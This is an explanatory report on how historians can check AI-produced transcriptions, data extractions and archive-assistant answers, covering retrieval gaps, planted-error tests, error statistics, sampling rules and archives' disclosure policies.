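That estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. Litvak had to rewrite the first set because it was too easy for the models. The best source of realistic errors is the tool's own past mistakes on similar documents. The planted errors should include names changed to similar names, numbers moved to the wrong column and deleted rows, because a checker who catches every wrong digit may still overlook a missing person.

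Such tests also show how many false alarms a checker raises. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors overall and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Without planted errors, the experts' agreement with most of the AI's ratings could have meant either that the ratings were good or that the experts were not looking closely.

AI checkers also need to be tested with planted errors. Stewart-Evans and colleagues first asked Claude to review their original table, and it rated the data as accurate. A second human reviewer had also found no significant errors, so Claude's verdict was right. The researchers learned that Claude would have approved a bad table too only by testing it on a version with planted errors.

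## What changes when the AI also chooses and summarises the documents?

When an AI tool chooses the documents as well as reading them, a historian can check every reference in its answer and still not learn what it missed, because they have only the pages it cited. A historian checking a transcription can spot omissions by comparing it with the whole page.

### From a question to an answer with references

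Most archive assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from passages that a search has just found. There are four steps:

1. The archive scans some of its documents, and software turns the scans into text.
2. Software cuts the text into passages and indexes them. A keyword index records the words in each passage. A semantic index represents its meaning as a list of numbers, so that a question about unemployment can lead to a letter about men losing their jobs.
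3. When someone asks a question, the software ranks the passages by how well they match it and keeps the top few.
4. A language model receives the question and those passages, and writes an answer with references to them.

The cut-off in step 3 can be severe. In *A Preliminary Study of RAG for Taiwanese Historical Archives* (2025), GPT-4o received only the five highest-ranked passages. Finn and Khosrowi, in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, cite a 2024 description of the European Parliament's assistant, which used at most ten documents per answer. The assistant chose them from the 75,000 files that had been quality-checked, out of 1.5 million, so the other 95% could not contribute to any answer.

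A relevant document can also drop out at the other steps:

| Step | Why a relevant document may be missing from the answer |
|---|---|
| Scanning and transcription | Nobody has scanned it, or the transcription is unusable |
| Indexing and search | It uses different words from the question |
| Cut-off | It ranks eleventh and the tool keeps ten |
| Writing | The model receives the passage but leaves it out |

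When Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026, *Lighthouse*) built an assistant for civil rights collections at the University of South Carolina, they discarded machine transcripts that contained too little recognisable language and trained a model on the rest. The transcript of one printed page was two words long. In a pilot, newer AI models transcribed handwriting fluently but were less reliable on names, and the team decided that losing information was better than inventing it. That choice is defensible, but a user who asks about someone named only in a discarded letter gets no indication that the letter exists.

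A semantic search can miss a whole decade of sources when their wording differs from the query's. In *HistoRAG*, Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026) searched for coverage of computers in 102,189 articles that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published between 1950 and 1979. When they used terms from the 1970s, such as "Computer" and "EDV" (electronic data processing), none of the top 50 passages came from the 1950s. Early articles used words like "Elektronenhirn" (electronic brain). Adding the older terms helped, but only 4.2% of the passages then came from 1950 to 1954, compared with 10.9% of the collection.

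Precision and recall separate what a citation check can reveal from what it can't. For a search, precision is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages retrieved. Suppose 40 passages in an archive bear on a question and the assistant reads five of them, all relevant:

precision = 5/5 = 100%

recall = 5/40 = 12.5%.

A researcher could confirm the precision by opening the five references, but to work out the recall they would also need to know about the other 35 passages, which none of the references lead to.

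A separate keyword search is an easy way to look for some of the documents that the AI's search missed. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann compared keyword and semantic search on readers' letters about computers and automation. The keyword search found 163 letters and the semantic search found 134, but only 21 letters appeared in both sets of results. They had capped the semantic search at 150 passages, so it could not have found everything. But when a language model scored the 142 letters that only the keyword search had found, most appeared to be highly relevant.

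Missing a letter arguably counts as automation bias if one more search would have found it, but not if nobody has scanned it, because the researcher never had access to it.

### The "instant history" argument

Finn and Khosrowi argue that an assistant that answers historical questions hides how much interpretation an answer requires, which is a more basic problem than missing documents.

Early assistants include the European Parliament's Archibot, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, and Chat, on the National Library of Luxembourg's website eLuxemburgensia. The US National Archives has piloted another, Archie AI. Users can ask these assistants to find documents or to answer questions about the past. The suggested questions include "What was the Maastricht Treaty?" and a request for a summary of what happened on 1 January 1944. The assistants reply with a few short paragraphs and references.

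A historian who finds documents through a catalogue still has to work out who wrote each one, for what purpose, and why an institution kept it. An AI assistant selects a few documents and summarises them as an account of the past, so the user may not notice that these questions need asking. For example, Luxembourg was under German occupation on 1 January 1944, so a summary of its newspapers from that day would largely repeat what the occupiers allowed them to print, even if every sentence had an accurate reference.

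Finn and Khosrowi worry that users will come to see archives as complete and tidy, and history as a matter of looking up the right answer. They think the marketing encourages this. The European Parliament invites people "to chat directly with the Archive's documents", and Archie AI called itself an "Expert Archivist", which dismayed some of the human archivists. Finn and Khosrowi suggest calling the output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer, and telling users how many documents it draws on.

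Finn and Khosrowi did not test users, so their argument rests on how institutions present the tools and on comments from the public. They acknowledge that people misunderstood archives long before AI, but reply that assistants are more opaque and more prone to error than the experts they may replace. That reply will weaken as models improve, but the objection about partial archives will still apply, because a model can read its documents perfectly and still have read only some of them.

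Some of the assistants' answers warn that the documents may be biased or say they are based only on those documents, and the Luxembourg site warns that Chat may be inaccurate. But a user who knows little about the subject may not recognise an error even after reading these warnings.

### The case for asking archives questions

People who build these tools reply that, without them, people usually find nothing. The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *The Living Library* (2026), about the assistants the library developed with Microsoft, calls most collections "functionally invisible" because their catalogues serve people who already know what they are looking for. One of the library's tools is a talking avatar of Roosevelt, and *The Living Library* lists the risk of attributing to a real person words he never said as unresolved.

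The Smithsonian has had some success using AI to find links between collections. Sloan (2026), in *How the Smithsonian is using AI to connect artifacts*, reports that researchers found a silversmith's advertisement from around 1774 for a creamer similar to one in the National Museum of American History. Finding it by hand would have meant searching several catalogues. A curator can check this kind of discovery by comparing the advertisement with the creamer, and it doesn't matter much if the search missed other silversmiths.

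The volume of material is another strong argument for using AI to choose documents. Active History's series for historians, *AI and Collaboration* (2026), includes an essay called "Can You Read Two Million Pages? An LLM Can Help". Nobody can read two million pages for one project, so historians who refuse AI will still choose documents with a catalogue or a keyword search, which also miss things. In the *Spiegel* collection, over 61% of the articles that matched computer-related keywords came from the 1970s and only 10.7% from the 1950s.

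There seems to be little published evidence on how accurate the public assistants' answers are. A 2025 study that Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann cite found that legal research tools that also use RAG hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Current models would probably do better, but answers with references can still contain invented claims.

### Agents that search on their own

A research agent is a language model that plans its own searches, reads the results and decides what to look for next. The best evidence on agents in historical collections comes from *TRACE*, in which Bian, Puren and Cafiero (2026) tested their own agent on 1,752 questions about France in 1887. The collection held 3,386 documents from parliamentary debates and two Paris newspapers, and the text contained many OCR errors.

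TRACE divides a question into smaller ones, each aimed at one part of the collection. It then alternates between searching for passages and reviewing them, accepting, rejecting or holding each one. For each passage it accepts, it records a reason of up to 120 characters. Finally, it gives the highest rank to the documents it accepted for the most sub-questions. A question costs about two cents and takes just under three minutes.

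Bian and colleagues measured how many of the relevant documents appeared in the top ten results:

| Method | All questions | Questions comparing different sources |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 64.3% | 18.0% |
| Semantic search | 73.4% | 30.2% |
| TRACE | 85.6% | 67.4% |

This supports the builders' case, since the agent missed far fewer documents than either kind of search alone. But it still missed about a third when the question required a comparison, such as how a newspaper and a parliamentary debate treated the same event. Historians often ask such questions. Letting an agent search also doesn't guarantee better coverage, since two other agents scored 58.6% and 38.5% overall, worse than plain keyword search.

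The missed documents dropped out for different reasons:

- TRACE never retrieved 36.5% of them.
- It retrieved 36.8% but judged them irrelevant.
- It held 9.3% for later and never accepted them.
- It accepted 17.4% but ranked them below tenth place.

TRACE had found nearly two thirds of the missed documents but then discarded them or ranked them too low. Listing the rejected and held documents on screen could let a historian recover some of them, though the list might be long. Bian and colleagues plan to let users inspect the held documents before the final rejection.

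The test is easier than real research in some ways. It covers a single year, and its questions have known answers in known documents, whereas a historian often can't say beforehand what would count as relevant. Researchers at six institutions have had access to TRACE since March 2026, but Bian and colleagues have not yet tested whether its recorded reasons make checking easier.

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann see a drawback in automatic planning even when it works. They want historians to write the search themselves and ask their interpretive question only after choosing the sources. This makes researchers think about how what they are searching for differs from what they want to know. An agent that turned the question into searches for them would hide that difference. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann have not shown that historians who work this way find more or reason better.

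General-purpose chatbots are also getting access to archives. *Test our new AI integration*, published by Riksarkivet (the Swedish National Archives) in September 2026, invites researchers to connect ChatGPT, Claude or another assistant to the archive's collections. The assistant can then search the collections, retrieve images and read machine transcriptions of handwriting, including court records from the 1600s. Riksarkivet asks users to report what works and what doesn't, so it is too early to say how much these assistants miss.

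### The illusion of exploratory breadth

Messeri and Crockett (2024) introduced the idea of an illusion of exploratory breadth, which Macnamara fears in data extraction. Archive assistants seem especially likely to leave people believing that they have seen everything, because a well-organised answer does not show how much it leaves out. Historians who searched digitised newspapers by keyword faced a similar danger, but they saw a list of results and knew that they had not read the rest of the paper.

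Finn and Khosrowi quote a LinkedIn user who welcomed Archibot because it made history available in a way that was "not filtered, not opinionated". But according to the description they cite, Archibot was filtering 1.5 million files down to ten at most.

One enthusiast's comment doesn't show how common the illusion is or whether historians share it. Researchers could measure it by asking people what share of the relevant documents they think they have seen, then comparing their estimates with the true share in a collection like TRACE's. Someone who guessed 95% when the assistant had found 67% would have the illusion. Nobody seems to have run this test with an archive assistant.

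To prevent gaps in time, Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann divide the period into windows, such as five years each, and retrieve the same number of passages from every window. A researcher would then see something from the early 1950s even if later articles matched the question better. The early passages may be less relevant, so a language model scores each one against criteria the historian wrote and gives a reason, and the historian decides what to keep. Retrieving equal numbers from each window won't correct a search that neglects one region or social group.

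Summaries can mislead even when a historian has chosen the sources. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann selected 65 readers' letters and had language models write about them. Several of the texts claimed that the public mood shifted in 1964. One letter cited as evidence said that *Der Spiegel*'s coverage was practically creating a mood of panic. When the researchers read the whole letter, they found that its writer was criticising the magazine for contradicting itself. The quotation was real, but one reader's complaint about a magazine is weak evidence that the public mood had shifted.

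### Systems that keep the source in view

Three systems from 2026 are designed to keep the source documents visible to users who read the AI's answer, in part through provenance links. Their developers measured the software's performance, but not whether historians who used it caught more errors.

Hufe, Griesshaber and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos*, describe a program that shows the scanned page beside the conversation. The historian confirms which pages to use, compares a trial extraction with the scan and approves the final instructions before the program processes the remaining pages. Each row of the resulting table includes its source page number.

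The team tested only Chronos's extraction, and accepted all its actions automatically instead of having someone review them. On German patent registers and French trade directories, Chronos missed 32 of 10,128 entries. On ten pages of American newspapers, it missed 201 of 506 articles and headlines, or about 40%. A record counted as found only if at least 80% of its text matched, so Chronos may have cut or joined some of the missed items wrongly instead of skipping them.

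Yet the newspaper text that it did match had a character error rate of only 1.8%. A historian who checked those rows against their pages would find almost no errors and might conclude that the extraction had gone well. The page viewer could reveal the missing articles only to someone who started from the page and looked for each article in the table.

Lighthouse relies on answers that experts approved in advance. For the more interpretive questions, three history graduate students answer separately, a scholar combines their answers, and another expert rates the result. If a user's question matches a prepared one, the assistant can give the approved answer with its sources. Otherwise a language model may answer, and in the example Aydin and colleagues show, its answer cites no sources.

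Aydin and colleagues tested several versions of Lighthouse on 50 factual questions and ten interpretive ones, and scored each answer by how closely its wording resembled a reference answer. The version that retrieved prepared answers did best on the factual questions, unsurprisingly, since the developers had trained it on the test questions. The test can't show how Lighthouse handles questions nobody anticipated. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can also depend more on style than on content.

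One of their examples supports Finn and Khosrowi's worry about single answers. The question was whether the activist John McCray needed to organise the Progressive Democratic Party, which sought to increase Black political participation. One student answered yes, and another wrote "Not necessary, but effective." The combined short answer called the party "essential" and left out the disagreement. Human experts wrote the combined answer, so better software would not have prevented this loss, but showing users the separate answers would have.

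*AI Historian* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the third system to the *Shiji*, a history of early China that spreads events across the biographies of different people. The system works out when the events in each sentence took place and keeps a link to the sentence, so that historians can compare what several people were doing at the same time. For example, one biography describes the ruler Liu Bang gathering scattered soldiers after a disastrous defeat at Pengcheng, while another describes an official sending reinforcements from the rear. Seeing the accounts together could prompt a historian to ask how the army recovered so quickly.

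Lu and colleagues scored the dates by how far they overlapped with dates that experts had agreed on:

score = months in both ranges / months in either range.

If the experts placed an event between March and June and the program placed it between May and August, the ranges would share two of six months and the score would be 33%. AI Historian scored 86.2% on 244 sentences, compared with 81.3% for people working alone and 17.1% for a language model with a simple prompt. AI Historian took 14 minutes, and the people took an hour and a half.

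The program's small advantage over people is weak evidence because only six people took part, each on a different set of passages. The program scored 100% when the clues were in one biography. When it had to connect two, it scored 71.2% and people scored 67.1%. Lu and colleagues had selected the passages and used modern Chinese translations, so the program did not have to find the relevant texts or read classical Chinese. They have since run it on 75 texts in about two days, a task estimated to take one researcher 169 working days, but their accuracy figures come only from the six test cases.

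### What a scholar loses by not reading

A scholar who reads only what an assistant selects may lose knowledge that accuracy scores don't measure. FromThePage's *The AI Encyclical and the Question of Efficiency* (2026) quotes Laura Morreale, who had compared Gemini's transcription of a Crusader-era manuscript with her own. Many of the differences were reasonable editorial choices by Gemini, such as keeping an abbreviation she had expanded. Even so, Morreale felt she was "losing something" because she had not processed the text herself.

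Transcribing is slow, which gives a reader time to notice things nobody has asked about. Finn and Khosrowi mention a telling change of ink or handwriting, which a transcription usually leaves out. A historian who saw that a clerk had added a line later might doubt the whole entry. An assistant that works from the transcription can't point out the addition, and the user is unlikely to ask about it.

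But the scholar loses something only if they would otherwise have read the document. Morreale hoped that AI would help with tedious financial records, and FromThePage gives an example from the account books of Jeremiah White Graves. The books mention an enslaved man whose name may read "Aubry" or "Caly", and two entries may be the only record of his name. The volunteer who had transcribed Graves's diaries was too intimidated to start on the account books. An AI draft handled the five-column layout, so the editor could concentrate on the content of the entries.

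Someone still has to decide between "Aubry" and "Caly", and historians who leave all the tedious volumes to AI may lose the skill to do so, much as Bainbridge warned. Finn and Khosrowi cite studies suggesting that careless use of chatbots may weaken critical thinking and research skills. There seems to be no direct evidence on manuscript reading. A university could test this by teaching one group of students with AI drafts and another without, then asking both to read the same unfamiliar page without AI.

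## How do unnoticed errors affect historical claims, and how much checking is enough?

The same error can undermine one claim without affecting another. If an AI tool misreads "Carver" as "Carter" in a guest register, a count of visitors from Ohio is still right, but a search for the Carver family misses an entry. How much a historian needs to check therefore depends on the claim as well as on how many errors remain.

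### How many errors are left

Let *e* be the share of entries that the AI got wrong, *d* the share of those errors that a checker catches and corrects, and *w* the share of right entries that the checker wrongly changes. Then:

share still wrong = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w.

In the experiment on threatened animals, people who had the full article caught roughly 74% of the errors, and people who had an AI explanation caught roughly 40%. If 100 entries (2%) in a table of 5,000 ledger entries were wrong, checking at those rates would leave 26 and 60 errors respectively, provided the checker introduced no new ones.

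When errors are this rare, mistaken changes matter too. A checker who spoils 1% of the 4,900 right entries adds 49 errors, nearly twice the 26 that the better checker missed. Checking improves the table only if

w < ed / (1 − e),

which is about 1.5% here. People with the full article rejected about 9% of right answers. If they had typed a new value each time, they would have made this table much worse. A historian who doubts an entry would usually look at the page again and leave it alone, so most false alarms should do no harm. Still, a project should keep the AI's original values in case it needs to restore them.

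Catch rates in real research could easily be lower than 74%. The participants knew that checking was their job, the articles were in clear print, and the researchers discarded answers from people who never opened the evidence. Nearly a third of the answers were wrong, and people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Knowledge of the period should raise the catch rate, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Even at 74%, a historian who compares only a random half of the entries with the page would miss about 63 of the 100 errors.

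### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose the historian adds up the wages in the ledger, and each remaining error makes a wage ten shillings too high or too low. If the direction is random, the errors partly cancel. With 60 of them, the total will typically be off by about

10 × √60 ≈ 77 shillings.

But if the tool keeps reading a faded 1 in the tens column as a 2, every error is in the same direction. The 26 errors that the better checker missed would then add 260 shillings, so the table with fewer errors would give the less accurate total.

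But random errors cancel in a count only when about as many entries wrongly leave the category as wrongly enter it. Suppose only 50 of the 5,000 entries concern widows, and the tool puts a random 2% of entries in the wrong category. It misses one widow and wrongly adds 99 other entries (2% of 4,950), so the count comes to 148.

Language models are particularly likely to make systematic errors because they favour common words and spellings. Suppose the ledger lists ten women among its blacksmiths, and the tool records six of them as men, for example by reading "Frances" as "Francis". This adds only 0.12% to the error rate but removes 60% of the women. A historian might be using the ledger specifically to find these women, but would have no reason to recheck an entry with a plausible name like "Francis".

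Systematic errors can also create a false trend. Gardella and colleagues found that a model called Surya often misread unclear Spanish words in the Uruguayan files as English ones. Anyone who used its transcriptions to study American influence on the dictatorship could overcount English words, especially in the years with the worst microfilm.

### Measured effects on later analysis

The best evidence on systematic error comes from older OCR. *Quantifying the impact of dirty OCR on historical text analysis* (Hill and Hengchen, 2019) compared OCR of more than 2,000 eighteenth-century texts with hand-typed versions. Excluding punctuation and numbers, the two collections had almost the same number of characters, about 328 million each, but the OCR version had 2.7 million different words and the typed version had 0.75 million.

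Many of the errors involved the long s (ſ), which printers of the time often used and which looks like an f. The OCR software evidently could not recognise it. "S" was the only letter that made a word significantly more likely to be wrong. About a fifth of the 500 most common words, excluding words like "the", differed between the versions. "Fame" reached the top 20 in the OCR version, presumably because the software read "ſame" as "fame". A historian who relied on that count might wrongly conclude that eighteenth-century writers were preoccupied with reputation.

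Because this error is so regular, software can partly repair it. Hill and Hengchen suggest changing "f" to "s" wherever the OCR word is not in a historical dictionary. That would correct "rofe" to "rose" but miss errors that form real words, such as "fame" for "same".

OCR errors also make it harder for software to find names. In *Assessing the Impact of OCR Quality on Downstream NLP Tasks*, van Strien, Beelen and colleagues (2020) ran a standard name-finding program on newspaper articles, most of them apparently from the *Sydney Morning Herald*, and scored its results on the OCR text against its results on text that volunteers had corrected. The score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.87 for people in the best quarter of their quality scale to 0.63 in the worst. For places, it fell from 0.76 to 0.54. The real losses are probably larger, because the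 test included only words that the researchers could match between the two versions, about 30% of the words in the worst texts.

Current models transcribe text much more accurately, but their character error rate (CER) can still be a poor guide to how well they preserve names. For *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription*, Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues (2026) marked 5,209 names, dates and identifiers in the 175 Uruguayan documents and looked for each one in the output of 17 systems.

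| | Surya-OCR | Qwen 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Character error rate | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| All marked items exactly right | 67% | 85% |
| Names of people exactly right | 53% | 85% |
| Identifiers exactly right | 68% | 79% |

If an archive chose Surya for its lower character error rate, exact searches would miss almost half of people's names. These figures also exclude invented names, because the test did not penalise systems for them.

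### Does AI correction help historians?

Asking a language model to clean up bad OCR can make the text less accurate. In *Small-Scale Testing on Generative AI and Post-OCR Correction in Historical Datasets*, Armaselu (2025) gave ChatGPT-4 fifty sentences from a Montesquieu story published in 1783. The word error rate rose from 7.55% to 18.01%. The model changed "desiroit" to the modern "désirait", and sometimes reordered or rephrased the text. When Armaselu told it to keep historical forms, the rate was 12.31%, still worse than before correction. Some of the apparent errors came from missing accents in the reference text, and ChatGPT-4 is now an old model.

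Newer models do better on newspapers. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the character error rate by an average of 44.5%, and Qwen3.7 Max reduced the word error rate by 61%. The accuracy of the text before correction probably matters as much as the model. Montesquieu's text was already more than 92% correct, so most changes the model could make would introduce errors.

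Backer and Hyman (2025), in *Bootstrapping AI*, argue that error rates are the wrong test for historians. They worked with letters by the American union leader Samuel Gompers, kept as poor copies in a letter-press book. Tesseract, an older OCR program, had an average word error rate of 35.6% on a thousand of these letters. ChatGPT-4o lowered the rate to 20.3% when it corrected Tesseract's text, and to 12.0% when it read the images directly.

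They also trained small models to correct the OCR cheaply. The most precise of these had a median precision of 92.6%, meaning that about 93% of the words it produced for a typical letter were in that letter, even though it raised the average character error rate from 20.1% to 30.3%. ChatGPT-4o, working from the images, reached a median precision of 95.6%. The small models also improved the precision of name-finding over Tesseract.

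Backer and Hyman say that historians should care most about precision because they are used to sources with gaps, but their methods do not allow for invented evidence. This is convincing for a historian who wants examples of what Gompers wrote, but it is a poor rule for one who wants to say that he never mentioned a subject, because a model could leave out half of each letter and still score 100% on precision.

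### Four uses of the same transcription

| Use | Most damaging error | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Misread or missing search terms | Search for variants and for cases known to be there |
| Counting | Errors that mostly go one way | Read a random sample by hand |
| Quoting | Any error in the passage | Compare the whole passage with the image |
| Claiming absence | Missed entries and misread names | Read the pages where the evidence should be |

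**Searching** tolerates the most error, provided that the historian needs only some good examples. A test of leading newspaper databases, *Are Searches in OCR-generated Archives Trustworthy?*, found an average error rate of 18% for single words in body text and a far higher one in advertisements. Someone could still find a few articles about a strike, but a historian of shopping who needs the advertisements would have more trouble. *How to do lexical quality estimation* (2016) cites a study of English documents in which lowering the word error rate by about 10 percentage points could raise recall, the share of relevant documents found, by 9 or 10 points.

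Search software can also allow for small misreadings. In Mariño and colleagues' test, the traditional program DocTR ranked thirteenth when names and dates had to match exactly, but fourth when two characters could be wrong. Many of its errors were missing accents or an "n" for "ñ". DocTR took 0.57 seconds per page, while Qwen took 53.9, so on one machine the archive's three million pages would take DocTR about 20 days and Qwen about five years. DocTR may be good enough for a first search, but allowing two wrong characters would make a search for file number 4817 return file 4811 too.

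The historians whom Traub, van Ossenbruggen and Hardman (2015) interviewed for *Impact Analysis of OCR Quality* used digital archives mainly early in their research, to explore a topic and find material for close reading. They knew that OCR errors might bias their results but could not say by how much. This uncertainty matters little during exploration, but much more if a historian uses the number of search results as evidence.

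**Counting** is more vulnerable to unnoticed errors because nobody looks at most of the entries. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025), a comparison of "slave" and "servant" in nineteenth-century American newspapers, warns that a program counts the misreading "slove" as a separate word. If OCR garbled "slave" more often than "servant", newspapers would seem to have preferred the euphemism. The researchers used software to suggest likely misreadings, and people judged which suggestions were OCR errors. This works for "slove", but when a language model misreads a word, it is more likely than OCR to produce another real word, which such a search would miss.

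**Quoting** requires every word to be right, but it is also the use that takes the least work to check, since a historian who quotes 40 passages has to compare only those with the images. Quotations need this check even when a model's error rate is low. Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026), in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, trained two models on eighteenth-century print and tested them on about 10,000 lines. The language model, a version of Qwen, had a character error rate of 0.6%, compared with 1.05% for the specialised OCR model. Yet Qwen changed "Antient history" to "Ancient history" and "rigorously enforced" to "merely enforced". The first change matters to a historian of spelling, and the second could reverse an argument about the law. Vesalainen and colleagues still think Qwen's lower error rate may outweigh this risk, even for editors, if they know what to watch for.

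**Claims of absence** are the hardest to support. Qwen 3.6 preserved 85% of the names of people in the Uruguayan files, so an exact search would miss someone named only once about 15% of the time. If someone is named three times and the errors are independent, the chance of missing every mention falls to 0.15³ ≈ 0.3%. But if the model misreads the name in the same way each time, the chance stays close to 15%. This might happen with an unusual surname, which a model could keep replacing with a more common one.

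The source may also leave people out. *Missing data as data* (Basiri and Brunsdon, 2022) gives the example of burglary counts taken from insurance claims. A district with no claims may have had no burglaries, or its residents may have been too poor to buy insurance. A ledger extraction may contain no women because none worked there, because the clerk recorded their wages under their husbands' names, or because the AI skipped or misread their entries. Checking the extraction against the page can rule out only the AI error.

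A historian can first test the search on cases known to be in the source. If it finds 18 of 20 people an earlier scholar recorded in the ledger, it probably finds most of the others, though people scholars have already noticed may have clearer entries. The historian should then read by eye the pages most likely to contain relevant entries. For women blacksmiths, those might be the forge's payrolls, which could take an afternoon to read, while the whole archive would take months.

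### When a random sample contains no errors

A historian making a count can decide how much to check by reading a random sample. If *n* random entries contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which Basiri and Brunsdon credit to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the rule.

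| Entries checked, all right | Error rate is probably below | Errors possible in 5,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 250 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |

Even if 300 sampled entries contain no errors, the rest of the table could therefore contain dozens. That may be acceptable for calculating an average wage. Lowering the limit to 0.1% means checking ten times as many entries, so the historian might as well read the whole ledger. The rule applies only when the sample contains no errors. Six errors in 300 entries suggest a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

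The rule also assumes that the person checking would notice an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, but tells them to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before they trust a count of zero. If the checker catches only a share *d* of the errors, the limit becomes

3 / (n × d).

If a checker who catches every error finds none in a random sample of 300 entries, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. If the checker catches only 40% of errors, the limit rises to about 2.5%. A small sample that someone reads slowly, before seeing the AI's version, may be more useful than a large one that someone skims.

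Choosing the sample is just as important. Neither the first 300 entries nor 300 entries from ten random pages is adequate, because errors tend to cluster on bad pages. The historian should also draw the sample from the source, not from the AI's table, because the table lacks any entries the tool left out, such as Ed Hale in the guest-register example. Picking random lines on random pages and then looking for them in the table gives omitted entries the same chance of being checked as the rest.

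Even a good random sample reveals little about rare cases. If the tool recorded six women blacksmiths as men, a random 300 of the 5,000 entries would include none of the six about 69% of the time. A historian interested in women blacksmiths should instead check every entry for a blacksmith, and some entries for other trades in case the tool got the occupation wrong too.

### Correcting the count with a hand-read sample

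A sample can also show which way the errors lean, and the historian can use this to correct the total without fixing every entry. Suppose a ledger has 5,500 entries and the historian reads a random 500 by hand. The AI labels 12% of the other 5,000 as widows. Among the 500, it finds 55 widows (11%) but the historian finds 70 (14%). The AI's figure is three points too low in the sample, so the corrected figure is

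12% − (11% − 14%) = 15%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out this method for averages and many other statistics, building on an older technique from survey sampling. For an average, the 95% confidence interval is

corrected figure ± 1.96 × √(s²/n + v/N).

Here *n* is the number of entries read by hand, *N* is the number that only the AI has read, s² is the variance of the AI's errors in the hand-read sample, and *v* is the variance of its labels on the rest. If the 15 missed widows were the AI's only errors, s² is about 0.029 and *v* about 0.106, so the result is 15% ± 1.7 points. The 500 hand-read entries alone would give 14% ± 3.0 points, so adding the AI's imperfect labels narrows the uncertainty by over 40%.

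This works because the AI made few errors. With a poor tool, the corrected interval can be wider than the one from the hand-read sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) adapts the method to the quality of the AI's labels to avoid this.

The correction gives a better total, but it doesn't show which of the other 5,000 entries record the missed widows, so it cannot support a quotation or a claim of absence. It works only if the sample is random, the human reading is correct and the AI tool has not learned from the sample, so a historian who uses the 500 entries to improve the prompt needs a new sample to correct the count.

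Historians often compare groups, and even an accurate tool can make those comparisons misleading. If widows made up 14% of each of two parishes, but one clerk's handwriting made the AI miss more of them, the AI might find 14% in one parish and 10% in the other. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated an analysis with labels that were 90% accurate and found that the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

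Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, replaces each label with a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (R/π) × (human reading − prediction).

*R* is 1 if a person has read the entry and 0 if not, and π is the chance of being read that the historian assigned to the entry. Dividing by π makes each entry that was read represent similar ones that nobody read. The historian then runs the comparison on the corrected values. Individual corrected values can be odd, even negative, but their averages are right.

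The chances need not be equal, which is convenient when a tool flags doubtful entries. Say it flags 400 of 5,000, and the historian reads half of those and one in twenty of the others:

| | Entries | Read by hand | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 200 | 30 | 30 × 2 = 60 |
| Not flagged | 4,600 | 230 | 5 | 5 × 20 = 100 |

The estimated error rate is 160/5,000 = 3.2%. Dividing the 35 errors by the 430 entries read would give 8.1%, which is too high because the historian deliberately read more of the doubtful entries. The method works only if every entry has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so a historian who reads only suspicious entries cannot use it.

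Both methods treat the human reading as correct, but a historian may misread a difficult manuscript. If the historian sees the AI's "Carter" first and accepts it, the sample records no error and the method has nothing to correct. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, therefore add a smaller sample in which an expert settles the reading. In their simulations, a classifier labelled 50,000 items, two people labelled about a tenth of them, and an expert reviewed about 25% of that tenth in two of the three main scenarios and 10% in the hardest one. Using all three kinds of label reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10–17% compared with leaving out the ordinary human labels, provided those labels were informative.

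The expert can focus on items where the two people disagree, but must also review a random share of those where they agree. Two readers who both expect "Francis" may both read it where the clerk wrote "Frances", and an expert who saw only disagreements would miss the error and leave a woman recorded as a man.

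## What do archives, editors and scholarly bodies ask of researchers who use AI readings?

Most archives, editors and scholarly bodies ask researchers to disclose that they used AI and to take responsibility for any mistakes. Few ask how much of the AI's output researchers checked against the source or how many errors they found, so a historian could often satisfy the disclosure rules without looking at any of the page images.

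### Rules for volunteer transcribers

The Library of Congress' *Can volunteers use AI to create transcriptions?*, updated in July 2026, allows volunteers to paste in AI text but gives two reasons for caution. Volunteers may not notice the errors, because AI fills gaps with words that could plausibly appear in a historic document. Those who use AI because they can't read the original probably can't check the AI's version either, so the library asks them not to submit it. The library also cares more about people reading closely and learning to decipher old documents than about producing as much text as possible.

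The library adds that AI usually transcribes worse than people do. This is less true of the best models now, at least for English handwriting, but the argument about skill still holds, because a volunteer who can't read the script has little chance of finding a good model's few errors.

The US National Archives gives nearly the opposite advice about hard pages. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* suggest that volunteers who can't make out half the words look at the machine's text, in case the AI could read some of them. The machine's text can help volunteers recognise letters they could not work out alone, but these are also the words they are least able to check.

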